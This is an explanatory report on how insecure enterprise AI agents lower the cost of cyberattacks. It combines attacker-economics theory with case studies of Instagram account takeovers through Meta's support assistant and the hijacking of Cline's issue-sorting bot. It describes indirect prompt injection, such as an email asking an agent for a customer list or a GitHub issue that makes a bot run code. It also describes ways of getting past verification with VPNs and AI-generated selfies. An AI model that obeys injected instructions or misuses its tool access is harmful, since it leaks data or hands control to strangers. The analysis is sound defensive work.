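# How insecure enterprise AI agents change the economics of low-skill cyberattacks

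## How attackers weigh cost against gain, and what a company's AI agent changes

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools as well as answer in text. A company that deploys one gives it tool access, meaning permission to read data or change things in other systems, such as a mailbox, customer database, code repository or refunds screen. This lets the agent do work that staff would otherwise do. But the agent takes instructions in ordinary language, and anyone who can write to the company can often write to the agent. Crimes that once required a programmer, or someone skilled at deceiving people by phone, may now require only a paragraph of text placed where the agent will read it. Whether this makes attacks on companies cheap and whether cheap attacks are profitable are separate questions, and much of the relevant theory predates AI agents.

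A small wholesaler might use an AI agent to read incoming mail, look up orders in the customer database and send replies. A stranger emails to ask about delivery times, and further down includes a request, worded for software, for a copy of the customer list. A clerk would see that a stranger shouldn't be asking for it. The language model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's email as one continuous text, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions it should follow. If it complies, it sends the list through the company's own mail server, using the company's own permissions, without the stranger having to guess a password or write malicious code.

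Security researchers call this prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its owner or user. At the wholesaler the injection is indirect, because the attacker put the text in something the agent reads. A fraudster who types such text into a company's public support chat injects it directly. When an injection gets someone else's agent to use its tool access for the attacker, the result is called agent hijacking. The weakness is older than language models. Computer scientists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. This matters for cost because the attacker can do whatever the deputy is allowed to do, and nothing more. If the wholesaler had let its assistant see only delivery dates, the same email could have revealed only a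 delivery date.

Here, a low-skill attacker is someone who can copy a published method, buy a tool or instruct an AI, but cannot find or build a new attack unaided. Discovery cost is what it takes to find a working attack for the first time, and repeat cost is what it takes to use a known attack on one more target. A research team may spend months finding an attack, but once the team publishes it, repeating it may cost no more than sending an email. Low-skill attackers wait for someone else to make the discovery, or pay a share of the discovery cost in the price of a tool. An attack that took long and difficult research may therefore still be within an amateur's reach, but a demonstration that costs a few cents doesn't show that an amateur could have devised the attack.

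### What an attack has to earn

An attacker who wants money can expect to make:

Expected profit = N × (p × m × V − c) − F − R

N is the number of targets the attacker tries, and p is the chance that each try succeeds. After a success, he still has to turn the stolen access or data into money, a step known as cash-out. The share of successes that he cashes out is m, and V is what he receives for each of those. The repeat cost, c, is the cost per target. F is the fixed cost, which he bears once, however many targets he tries. It includes setup costs and either the discovery cost, if he found the attack himself, or the price of the tool, if he bought it. R is the expected penalty, which is the chance of arrest multiplied by the loss he would suffer if arrested.

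*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter version, which it calls a toy model: profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the exploit. The longer version separates breaking in from cashing out, and repeat cost from discovery cost, because an agent may change one of each pair without changing the other. The bracketed term deserves the most attention because an attacker with enough targets can cover any fixed cost if the term is positive, even by a few cents, but loses more with each added target if it is negative.

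A deployed agent affects c most directly, because a script can send the message and the fraudster no longer has to talk to a suspicious employee during office hours. F should fall too, at least for plain-text methods, since someone who reads a published account needs little equipment to copy it. V depends on the agent's tool access. An assistant that can open mail, files and stored credentials offers more to steal than a single employee's password does. N may rise because many companies build on the same few models and assistant products, so wording that works against one of a vendor's customers may work against others. But a vendor that hosts the assistant can also fix the flaw for all its customers in an afternoon, which limits N to the targets the attacker has already reached.

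The effect on p is less certain. An agent may be easier or harder to fool than a trained employee, depending on its filters and on what its owner lets it do without asking. R could also rise or fall, since the fraudster leaves no voice recording but leaves messages in the agent's logs. A deployed agent usually does not change m, because the buyer of a stolen account does not care how the seller got it, and there are no more buyers than before. The exception is an agent that can itself issue refunds or send transfers, since the attacker can use it to get the money directly.

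In an example with invented figures, a fraudster phones helpdesks, asks for control of other people's accounts, and sells every account he gets for $200. Each attempt costs him $10 in time and one in fifty succeeds, so he takes in an average of $4 per attempt, loses $6, and gives up. The company then puts an AI agent on the helpdesk. An attempt now costs $0.50 and one in ten succeeds, so he takes in an average of $20 and gains $19.50. If he can sell only one in twenty of the accounts he steals, his average takings fall to $1 per attempt and his gain to $0.50.

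| Invented helpdesk fraud | Gain per try if every account sells | Gain per try if one in twenty sells |
|---|---|---|
| By telephone: $10 a try, 2% succeed | −$6.00 | −$9.80 |
| Only the cost falls: $0.50 a try, 2% succeed | $3.50 | −$0.30 |
| Only the success rate rises: $10 a try, 10% succeed | $10.00 | −$9.00 |
| Through the assistant: $0.50 a try, 10% succeed | $19.50 | $0.50 |

Either change alone would have made the fraud profitable if the fraudster could sell every account. If he can sell only one in twenty, he needs both changes, and below one in forty he loses money even with both. The fixed cost then determines how many targets he needs. If the method costs $5,000 to buy, he recovers his money after 257 tries when every account sells, and after 10,000 when one in twenty does. It would be hard to make 10,000 tries against the same company's assistant without being noticed.

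The formula includes the attacker's income but not the victim's loss, which may be far larger. For example, the theft of an account harms its owner even if nobody will buy the account from the attacker.

### Why defenders leave holes, and why attackers leave most of them alone

Incentives explain why companies remain profitable to attack at least as much as technology does, according to *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001). Its best-known example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that rejected a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so banks grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security. Another example, from the economist Hal Varian, is that computer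 owners might happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect themselves, but would hardly pay $1 to stop their machines from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

A support assistant raises the same problem. The company that deploys it keeps the saving in wages, but if a fraudster talks it into giving up an account, part of the loss falls on the account's owner. Many legal economists would place liability on the party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. Without such a rule, on Anderson's reasoning, that party may have no motive to act. Competition makes the problem worse because software markets reward whoever arrives first, as customers find it expensive to switch later. Anderson thought it perfectly rational for a vendor to ship early and fix the security by the third version.

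Anderson also gave a reason to think attack is easier than defence. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. A part-time attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but these probably don't include the attacker's bug. Anderson put the chance that they do at 10%, though his figures give about 1%, which strengthens his argument. The defender has to find every bug because the attacker needs only one. Anderson accepted that there could be exceptions, such as a single repair that removes a whole class of bugs, or a security-critical core small enough to check completely. A single repair seems unlikely for prompt injection as long as models read instructions and data as the same kind of text. Narrow tool access is closer to the small core.

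This reasoning predicts far more crime than occurs. In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet, many of them without basic precautions, yet only a small fraction became victims in any year. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explained the difference by distinguishing scalable attacks, which cost nearly the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which need some effort for each victim. Herley told a workshop that year, in a talk covered by Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), that sending ten million phishing emails costs almost no more than sending five million, so phishers email everyone as often as they can. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need richer victims whose wealth is visible from outside. By Herley's figure, fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average wealth.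 The rest are not worth individual effort, so their poor security goes unexploited.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, calculated the return on an attack that looks like easy money. Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account per million people attacked. If the method is so simple that a hundred criminals try it, they all end up in the same account and share the money in it. The expected return is then a hundred million times smaller than in the case that made the attack look attractive, and the attacker can't avoid the failures because he learns who the careless people are only by attacking. The formula also includes the chance that the bank catches the fraud after the break-in. Good fraud detection cuts the return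 on every kind of attack at once, so Florêncio and Herley suspected that a bank would often do better to spend on it than on making passwords harder to steal.

Careless people escape harm as long as they are careless in different ways, because no single attack then finds enough of them to be profitable. Florêncio and Herley concluded that diversity protects a population more than strength does. Companies that deploy the same assistant with the same default permissions lose some of that protection because they are careless in the same way. However, the theory covers consumers rather than companies, and only attackers who want money and have no particular victim in mind. A teenager who wants a famous username, or a former employee with a grudge, does not need to make a profit.

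Herley's later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, examines finding victims and getting paid, two steps he thought researchers had neglected. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one success in twenty tries to cover his costs. He then needs an outward sign that is about 500 times as common among the profitable people as among the rest. Few signs are that good. Herley's comparison is mammograms, which after decades of work flag women with cancer about 14.5 times as often as women without it. A company's public assistant makes the search a little easier because anyone can see that it exists. Its permissions are harder to see, but a fraudster who pays pennies per question can afford to find out by asking.

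Herley's prices are old, but they illustrate how getting paid (m) limits attackers. A thief with a bank password can usually make only transfers that the bank will reverse once it notices, so he needs a money mule, a person who accepts the reversible payment and sends the money on by a route that nobody can reverse. A mule lasts for one or two uses. The supply of mules, not of stolen passwords, limits the business, which would explain why stolen credentials sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. Criminals who took over whole computers could sell them for $100 to $180 per thousand. A network of hijacked machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. If an agent makes access cheaper but mules are the bottleneck, criminals end up with more access that they cannot sell.

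*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) examines when an attacker adopts a new method. It uses the same distinction between discovery cost and repeat cost. Building a working exploit for a newly found flaw is expensive, while continuing to use an old one is cheap, and mass attackers mostly draw on a shared pool of exploits that they buy or rent. Fewer machines remain open to an old exploit as owners install repairs. The model assumes this happens at a steady rate λ, so the share still open after time t is e^(−λt). In the model, the attacker does best by keeping the old exploit until it is no longer profitable. He waits longer when the new exploit is expensive to build, and less time when it would open up many machines that the old one cannot reach.

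Allodi and colleagues tested this model on about two million attack records that the security company Symantec had gathered from more than a million computers over up to three years. The records fit the model fairly well. Attackers generally used one exploit per version of a program and ignored its other flaws. A computer's next attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after roughly 800 days, and about a fifth of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. The one clear exception involved two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, for which somebody had copied and rearranged exploit code with almost no effort. The statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and the data go back to 2013. Allodi and colleagues also concede that the pattern could arise because very few people can write exploits,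 rather than because attackers are lazy.

Under either reading, agents could shorten the long delays, by making new exploits easier to develop if attackers are lazy or by supplying the skill if they lack it. In the model, as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero, the attacker becomes the all-powerful adversary of security textbooks, who exploits every vulnerability. Low-skill attackers are the clearest case of the work-averse attacker. They will probably repeat a few published methods for as long as those work, which depends on how quickly vendors and their customers close the holes.

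### Do language models favour the attacker?

Most of this theory assumes that effort on a single victim is expensive because a person has to do the work. Language models do some of that work for cents, and authors disagree about the consequences.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev (2024), who both work at the cable company Comcast, expect AI to narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, whichever side starts ahead. They argue that AI helps both sides, but the side that is ahead has less left to gain. In a traditional company, the attacker starts ahead, because a criminal can send a phishing email to every employee and needs only one of them to fall for it. AI then helps the defender catch up. In a company with a zero-trust design, the system verifies every request and takes nobody's identity for granted. The defender starts ahead there,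 because an intruder has to succeed at several steps in a row and the defender has to stop him only once, so AI helps the attacker catch up.

They do not expect this to reduce crime. AI lowers the skill that crime requires and improves its results, so they expect more criminals in more lines of business. They also expect a few large organisations to sell complete AI-based tools, and the many smaller gangs to become merely their customers. A low-skill attacker would then face a lower F and have less to learn. Garg and Dev call their conclusion a hypothesis. The paper contains no data or formal model, and the conclusion depends on the assumption that whoever is behind gains more from the same technology.

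Carlini and colleagues observe that attackers have so far had to choose between hitting millions of people in the same crude way and studying one rich victim closely. Language models, they argue, let attackers do both, because a person no longer has to read each victim's files and work out what would hurt. They tested this on half a million emails from about 150 employees, which became public after the energy company Enron collapsed. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its hits correct. A language model cost between $60 and $100 and found over 600, with more than 95% correct. When they gave a stronger model each employee's whole correspondence and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to, it identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague, though it hadn't been asked about affairs. Processing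 everyone's mail that way would have cost several thousand dollars.

Carlini and colleagues then had a model search for flaws in software with too few users to attract attackers: 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 19 had a real flaw. Three of the flaws were severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, not counting the researchers' time. They judged this still too expensive to be worth a criminal's while, and Herley's prices for hijacked computers suggest they were right. At $100 to $180 per thousand machines, a flaw that gave an attacker every user's computer would have earned roughly enough to cover the cost of running the model. But the price of running a model of given ability was falling fast. One small model was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 had been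 at its launch, for less than a hundredth of the price. The experiments date from early 2025, and the paper's remark that models trail human experts at finding flaws is now out of date.

The two papers agree that costs fall for criminals, but they disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more because they differ on how well attackers were doing beforehand. In Garg and Dev's account, attackers were already ahead and had little left to gain. Carlini and colleagues describe many targets that attackers had ignored, small programs and ordinary people who were safe because attacking them wasn't worth the effort. Florêncio and Herley found the same, and attackers have nearly everything to gain from these targets. The defenders of these targets are also badly placed to respond with AI of their own. When the researchers reported the flaws to the developers of the extensions, only one replied.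 Errors are also more harmful to defenders. An attacker whose model invents one flaw in ten loses a tenth of his income, whereas a defender whose model misses one attack in ten suffers a break-in.

The evidence favors Carlini and colleagues because they measured something, but they measured only the cost of finding flaws and secrets. Nobody in their experiments paid a ransom, so the claim that tailored blackmail would raise V and m is still an inference from what victims would presumably hate to see published. Their attacker is also a capable criminal group that already knows how to get into a computer, rather than a beginner. Both papers are probably right about different companies, with the gap narrowing at large firms that have a security department and widening at small suppliers that don't.

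A company's own agent complicates Garg and Dev's second picture in a way they do not discuss. A zero-trust design is strong because an intruder has to get past one check after another. An agent with wide tool access has already passed those checks on the company's behalf, so an attacker who hijacks it may need to succeed only once.

### Three routes to a cheaper attack

Press reports use "AI attack" for events with little in common economically. In one kind, the attacker hijacks the victim's agent, as the stranger did at the wholesaler. He needs little more than a way to put text in front of the agent, and the victim pays for the computing, so each try costs close to what sending a message does. The value of the attack depends on which tools the agent can use, and the company can reduce it by removing permissions. The older theory is least useful for this route, because the attacker gets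 something Herley took to be rare, a deputy inside each company that handles the details specific to that target at the company's expense, and a targeted attack therefore starts to have the costs of a scalable one.

In other cases, the attacker exploits ordinary flaws in the software around the model, not in the model itself. An agent connects to each system it works with through a program, often one written in a hurry. That program may answer requests without checking who sent them, or keep an access token (a digital key that lets one program act in another without a password) where an outsider can copy it. Better training of the model would not fix these flaws. Vendors have always had to repair flaws of this kind, and Allodi and colleagues' account of slow repair and long reuse should apply to them with little change. Agents add more connections, with wider permissions, in companies that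 did not previously run such software.

An attacker can also use his own AI. He rents a commercial model or downloads a free one, and has it write phishing letters, search for flaws or operate tools he could not operate himself. This lowers F and replaces skill, and it works just as well against a company that has never deployed an agent. Carlini and colleagues' experiments concern this kind of attack, as do most of Garg and Dev's predictions, so neither paper is evidence about how easily a company's own assistant misbehaves. The attacker also has to pay for the computing himself, and a supplier may refuse the work or close his account.

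A single crime can combine these routes, e.g. when an intruder uses his own AI to find a hole in the software that connects somebody else's AI to other systems. A rough way to sort the cases is to ask what would have happened if the company had used a clerk and a web form instead of an agent. The hijacking could not have happened, though the clerk might have fallen for a different trick. Most flawed connectors would not have been built. A database that was open to the internet all along would have stayed open, and the intruder with his own AI would have been unaffected.

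## Instagram accounts taken over through Meta's support assistant

In the spring of 2026, thieves took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant for password resets. Meta, Instagram's owner, had built the assistant to help locked-out users regain access, but for just over six weeks it also gave access to people who merely claimed to be those users. The thefts resemble the hypothetical helpdesk fraud described earlier, except that these thieves already had a market, because buyers have long paid for short Instagram usernames.

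Meta had reasons to automate its support. In March 2024, a group of state attorneys general asked the company to hire more people to handle complaints about stolen accounts, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024). That September, a group of users sued. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleged that Meta had "decimated" its support team in the layoffs of late 2022 and early 2023, and cited the attorneys general as reporting that takeover complaints had risen by 270% to 740% in one year. In December 2025, Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced that the company was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook. In March 2026, Meta (2026) released the assistant widely on Facebook and Instagram, promising replies in under five seconds and help with account problems "from start to finish", including password resets.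 It also began offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. These users are the hardest to serve safely because, without a password, they lack the usual way to prove who they are.

### From a private trick to a public one

Instructions for stealing accounts through the assistant began to spread on several Telegram channels on Sunday 31 May, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Pro-Iranian hackers had posted a video of the method. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that journalists checked the mailbox shown in the video and found that it had received the verification code. 404 Media first reported the story on Monday 1 June, in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

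By then vandals had posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, and from the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017. Other reported victims included the beauty retailer Sephora, the security researcher and former Meta employee Jane Manchun Wong, and a developer who held the name @albert, whom MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* identified as Albert Renshaw. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, a New York Times report by Isaac and Tan (2026) based on internal Meta documents, also named the home security company SimpliSafe. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama account but disputed that they had used the assistant, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

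The thefts had begun well before that weekend. In a filing included in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta said that the breach began on 17 April and that it discovered the breach on 31 May. Quartz (2026), citing 404 Media, reported that people were discussing the flaw on Telegram in March, whereas Isaac and Tan wrote that hackers found it in May. Meta's date is the best evidence for the first theft, since only Meta has the records. It suggests that a fairly small group used the method quietly for weeks. Meta noticed within a day once anyone on Telegram could copy the method. Hackers seeking publicity for a political message probably put an end to the thefts for profit.

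The same Sunday, Meta switched off the tool and cancelled every reset link it had produced, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska. On Monday, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had fixed the problem. On Tuesday, more users reported stolen accounts, and members of a Telegram channel claimed the method still worked and advertised usernames for sale, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers during AI chatbot attacks* (2026). Others said Meta had only removed a button from the app and scripts could still reach the assistant, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*.

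These claims come from victims and hackers. A victim may notice a theft days after it happens, sellers have an interest in saying that they can get more stock, and TechCrunch cautioned that it could not tell whether all the thefts involved the same technique. Meta told Nebraska that it had removed the faulty code from its live systems. But Stone's announcement of a fix on 1 June was premature in one respect, because four days later Meta still said that it would repair the faulty check before relaunching the tool. On 1 June, Meta seems only to have switched the tool off. It did not tell affected users that it had fixed the bug itself until 12 June, in its *Notice of security incident* (2026). Meta's count of victims covers only the period up to 31 May, so it cannot be used to determine whether thefts continued.

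### Was it prompt injection?

The faulty tool, High Touch Support, let locked-out users ask for a password reset link by email. Before sending the link, the system should have checked that the address the user gave matched the one on the account. Meta said a bug in "a separate code path" skipped this check, so the link went to whatever address the person supplied. Press accounts differ slightly, describing thieves who asked the assistant to attach a new address to the account. In both versions, an agent could change who controlled an account without adequate proof that the person asking was its owner.

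The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026) called the attack prompt injection in its title. Borecraft's *Instagram’s AI support bot got talked into resetting strangers’ passwords* also described it as an injection against an agent with authority over identity. But Meta's Stone told the New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent itself was not the cause.

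On the known facts, Meta was mostly right to blame ordinary code, though it had an obvious interest in doing so because it was about to sell similar agents to other companies. The attacker wrote to the assistant as a user and asked for what it was built to provide, so he did not have to disguise the request or persuade the model to break a rule. An ordinary web form that failed to compare the email addresses would have sent him the same link. Training the model better would not have been a dependable fix. A model can judge whether a story sounds plausible, but conventional code should check whether two email addresses match, because its answer does not depend on how the request is worded.

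The agent's role still contributed to the thefts. Password reset forms commonly send the link to the address on file and don't let the user enter another. An assistant that takes free-text requests and is meant to help people whose old address no longer works has to accept new addresses, so it needs a check that the form doesn't. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) uses the older term "confused deputy", which fits better than "prompt injection" because it leaves open whether anyone deceived a language model. Economically, the thefts were agent hijacking, since each attempt took little more than a message, but the technical flaw was in the software around the model. Malwarebytes also relayed a report from The CyberSec Guru of a later attack that manipulated the model through the wording of its input. That would be prompt injection, but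 it is a separate claim with little evidence behind it.

Sources also disagree about whether the attack could get past two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code, as well as the password. MacRumors reported that the assistant appeared to have bypassed it in some cases. CPO Magazine relayed the same complaint from victims, and Android Authority reported Wong's statement that thieves had taken a second, four-letter account of hers even though it had this protection. But Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who published the video, despite having reason to claim the opposite, admitted that their method failed against every account with a second factor.

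According to Meta's letter, the missing comparison let a stranger reset the password of any account, but he could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. This explains much of the confusion. Owners who had enabled it could still receive unexpected reset messages, find that their passwords no longer worked, and reasonably conclude that someone had got in. Wong's second account does not fit this explanation, because she reported losing it after Meta had switched the tool off. The thief may have used another method.

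### What a stolen username cost and what it earned

The thief copied a method from a video and wrote a request in plain language. He needed an email address and a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else and rents for a few dollars a month. Instagram treats logins from familiar places as less suspicious, so he used the VPN to appear to be near the account owner. Malwarebytes noted that lists of owners' home cities were available online. Sometimes Instagram demanded a video selfie, and both Malwarebytes and MacRumors reported that thieves passed this test with AI-generated video, which would have added to the cost and the skill required. When Instagram didn't demand a selfie, taking over an unprotected account took minutes, according to The Next Web. Nobody has published what it cost to discover the flaw, but thieves who learned of it on Telegram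 didn't have to pay that cost.

Estimates of how much the thieves made are much weaker. Krebs on Security reported the hackers' claim that the short usernames they had stolen were worth more than half a million dollars on resale. A social media post quoted in GB News' *'Massive exploit' of Meta AI chatbot* valued some individual usernames at hundreds of thousands. Malwarebytes and The Next Web both gave a more believable figure of thousands of dollars for a desirable username. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* mentioned reports that thieves had sold many high-profile accounts, and TechCrunch saw usernames offered for sale. All of these are asking prices, valuations or second-hand reports of sales, not records of payment.

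Even low figures leave room for profit, however. According to Isaac and Tan, the internal documents put the number of affected accounts at about 34,000. Intruders got into 20,000 of them, and more than 3,500 lost their usernames. If the claimed half million dollars were the value of all 3,500 names, each would be worth about $143 on average. Suppose a thief spends ten minutes on each attempt and values his time at $20 an hour, or $3.33 per attempt. If he gets into three accounts in five, and one in six of those has a name worth taking, each name costs him about $33. He would roughly break even if he sold only one in four. The wage and the time per attempt are invented, and the documents may leave out attempts that failed earlier, but the cost would have to be several times higher before an ordinary username became unprofitable.

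A thief who chose his targets would have done far better than this average. The attackers Herley describes struggle to tell from the outside which victims are worth the effort, but this thief sells the username itself, and anyone can see whether it is short or a common first name. He could not see whether the owner used two-factor authentication, but he could find out in one more conversation with the assistant.

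The assistant made accounts easier to steal, but the thief still had to find a buyer willing to risk Meta taking the name back. Isaac and Tan wrote that buyers of prominent accounts include cryptocurrency promoters and political operatives, who want the audience and may need it only briefly. A collector who wants to keep a name for years has more to lose if Meta reclaims it. Offering thousands of names for sale within a few weeks presumably also lowers their price. Malwarebytes mentioned another source of income, blackmailing businesses that depend on their accounts for marketing.

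### Older ways to steal the same account

TechCrunch reported that before the assistant, thieves who wanted a valuable username had to trick its owner into revealing a password, take over the owner's phone number, or bribe someone at a telephone company. In a phone number takeover, known as SIM swapping, the phone company moves the number to a card in the thief's phone, so he receives login codes sent by text message. TechCrunch and The Next Web put no price on any of these methods, so it is clear which steps thieves could skip by using the assistant, but not how much money they saved. A SIM swap requires a corrupt or careless employee for each victim, and the thief must share his takings with an accomplice who can later testify against him. Deceiving the owner requires a convincing message and an owner who falls for it. A username worth several thousand dollars can justify that effort and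 risk, but one worth $100 probably could not until the assistant made it easier to steal.

Krebs on Security judged that even codes sent by text message, the weakest form of two-factor authentication that Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the thefts. Thieves therefore still needed a SIM swap, which captures those codes, to take over an account protected this way. The owners of the most expensive names are probably the likeliest to have protected them, so the assistant mainly made cheaper names easier to steal.

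The closest comparison is with human support workers, whom fraudsters have long deceived by posing as locked-out customers. The Next Web claimed that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before making such a change. But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that fraudsters also talk human staff into handing over accounts, and that chatbots are just as eager to help. Business Insider's *Hackers tricked Meta chatbot into giving access to Instagram accounts* (2026) also reported a comparison with an "inexperienced" human.

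Goldin is right that a person can make the same mistake, but fooling a person is slower and less reliable. A telephone fraudster has to wait, improvise and risk reaching someone who has heard the story before. If he succeeds, he has fooled one employee, and the next may refuse him. The assistant replied in seconds at any hour and had the same flaw every time. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) made a similar point, contrasting one representative's wrong approval with the same approval repeated around the clock for anyone who finds the right request.

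Before Meta introduced the assistant, Instagram users seeking support could spend weeks exchanging messages with an automated ticketing system, according to a description by The CyberSec Guru that Krebs on Security quoted. The delay frustrated owners, but it also slowed each fraudulent attempt. Removing it made the process faster for owners and thieves alike. Without the missing check, only a second factor, an occasional selfie and a location that anyone could fake separated the two groups.

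Automation helped the defender in one respect, since Meta could close the tool to everyone in a day and cancel the links it had already sent. No company could do that with thousands of separately deceived employees. Meta could also count the suspicious resets afterwards, but it took 44 days to notice the problem. In its March announcement, Meta had credited its newer AI systems with preventing a takeover by connecting three events that looked harmless separately: a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile. A thief who used the assistant to rename an account produced the second and third events, and his VPN may have hidden the first.

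### Counting and restoring the accounts

Meta reported 20,225 affected people to Maine's attorney general, 30 of them in Maine, and 37 to Nebraska's. It counted people who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account a stranger had probably entered. Meta described its figures as an upper bound because the person who entered may sometimes have been the rightful owner. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the first report on the filing, presented the total as a minimum. Most of the gap between 20,225 and the 34,000 in the internal documents is probably accounts where a stranger reset the password but could not get in, though neither Meta nor Isaac and Tan explained the gap.

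An intruder could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth, and in some cases accessed a linked Facebook or Threads account. Meta told the states that it did not know what, if anything, intruders had looked at. The loss therefore extends beyond the 3,500 people whose names thieves took, but nobody can measure it.

Meta made every affected user pass a security check and choose a new password to get their account back. Business Insider found that the Obama, Sephora and Bentivegna accounts appeared to be back to normal by Tuesday afternoon. Ordinary users had a harder time. One user quoted by CPO Magazine spent six hours trying to reach a person, while the assistant supplied four broken links in a row. MacRumors also reported that some victims had no way to reach a person. Meta's letter and its notice to users both describe securing accounts, but neither mentions returning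 stolen usernames. The company offered no identity-theft protection, according to the Maine filing.

These notifications are the only official steps on record, and they are not penalties. A fine could come much later. In December 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta €251 million for a breach the company had reported in September 2018. The breach involved about 29 million Facebook accounts, 3 million of them in Europe, so the fine came to about €84 per European account. Regulators don't set fines by headcount, but at that rate the fine for the Instagram thefts would be at most €1.7 million, even if every victim were European.

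Meta could have prevented the thefts most easily, by comparing two email addresses before sending a link. Two-factor authentication would also have been easy, but 20,000 users would each have had to turn it on to guard against a flaw they couldn't see. Meta changed little afterward. Isaac and Tan quoted an internal decision to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and leave all other products running. Stone defended automated support by crediting the company's agents with a 30% rise in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts in 2025. That rise is a real benefit to weigh against the thefts, but Meta had already published a similar figure in December 2025, when it was still only testing the assistant, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

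## The Cline software release hijacked through an issue-sorting bot

Cline is a free AI coding assistant that programmers install in their code editor or run from a command line. Its maker, also called Cline, has raised $32 million from investors and announced its five-millionth installation around the start of 2026. On 17 February 2026, a stranger published an altered version of the command-line program under Cline's name, using publishing credentials exposed when someone hijacked the AI agent that sorted the company's bug reports. Most of the people put at risk had never dealt with that agent, unlike in the Meta case, where the assistant harmed the users it was supposed to serve.

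### What the bot could reach

Cline develops its software in public on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone with a free account can file an issue, usually a bug report or a request, and someone then has to read it, label it and ask for missing details. On 21 December 2025, Cline gave this work to an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. Cline wanted to reduce the burden on maintainers, according to Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection* (2026).

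The agent could read the code but not change it, and it could reply to issues, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). But Cline had also let it run commands on the machine where it worked and set it to respond to any GitHub user. By default, Claude's coding agent responds only to people who have permission to change a project's code, CyberScoop reported. Rein Daelman of the security company Aikido had called overriding that default "extremely dangerous".

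A stranger could therefore get the agent to run their code just by putting an indirect prompt injection in an issue. The agent's machine shared stored files with a separate automated job that built test releases every night, and a conventional weakness in this sharing let an intruder move from the agent's machine to the nightly job. That job held access tokens for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line program, and for two marketplaces that distribute the editor extension. Cline used these tokens for test releases, but they also worked for real ones. Cline apparently did not realise how much an intruder could reach through the agent.

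### From private report to unauthorised release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the bot |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| 2 January | Khan tests the attack on a public copy of Cline's code |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan tries a developer and then the chief executive, without a reply |
| 28 January | An unknown person uses the method against Cline itself |
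| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that he holds working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every credential |
| 17 February | The altered release appears and stays up for about eight hours |

The theft almost certainly happened earlier than Snyk reported in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The security company wrote that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it, which makes it sound as if the intruder learned the method from his article, but the bot no longer existed by then. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used archives of public GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from 28 January.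 Whoever opened it copied the approach from Khan's tests, closed the issue after five minutes and retitled it "user error". Khan confirmed that his test copy had been public until recently. He had also noticed signs of tampering in Cline's nightly job between 31 January and 3 February.

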